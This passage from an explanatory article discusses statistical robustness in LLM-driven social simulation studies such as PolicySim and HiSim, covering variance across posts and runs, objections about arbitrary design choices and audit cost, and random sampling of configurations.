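Suppose the standard deviation is 6 percentage points between posts (τ) and 3 between matched runs of the same post (σ). Thirty matched runs with one post give a standard error of 6.0 points, while thirty split evenly across ten posts give 2.0. With only one post, the researcher can't measure the variation between posts and would report an error of only 0.5 points (3/√30). *PolicySim*'s results come from one false post and have no error ranges, so both kinds of variation are unknown.

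### Two objections

One objection is that every method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. Surveys depend on the sample and the wording of questions, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have routines for dealing with this. In a multiverse analysis, for example, social scientists repeat an analysis under many defensible choices and report all the results. The objection is therefore a reason to adopt such routines for simulations. It also shows that it would be unreasonable to require a result to stay numerically identical under every change.

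The other objection is cost. Five false posts, four models, three persona wordings and five networks make 300 combinations. Testing two policies and a baseline ten times each on every combination would take 9,000 runs. An event in HiSim cost $20 to $30 to simulate, so at that price the runs would cost $180,000 to $270,000.

Ye and colleagues reply that the extent of the audit should depend on the claim. A study that only generates hypotheses needs a few checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that advises on policy needs the most. Researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and state which ones they left untested. This is sensible, but it assumes that researchers can guess which choices matter, and the May and October results for memory and activity show that such guesses can easily be wrong.

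Researchers can avoid much of the guessing by drawing combinations of choices at random. Running 30 of the 300 combinations once with policy A, once with policy B and once with no policy would take 90 runs and cost $1,800 to $2,700 at HiSim's prices. That sample is too small to measure the effect of each choice separately, but large enough to see whether A usually beats B when all the choices vary.
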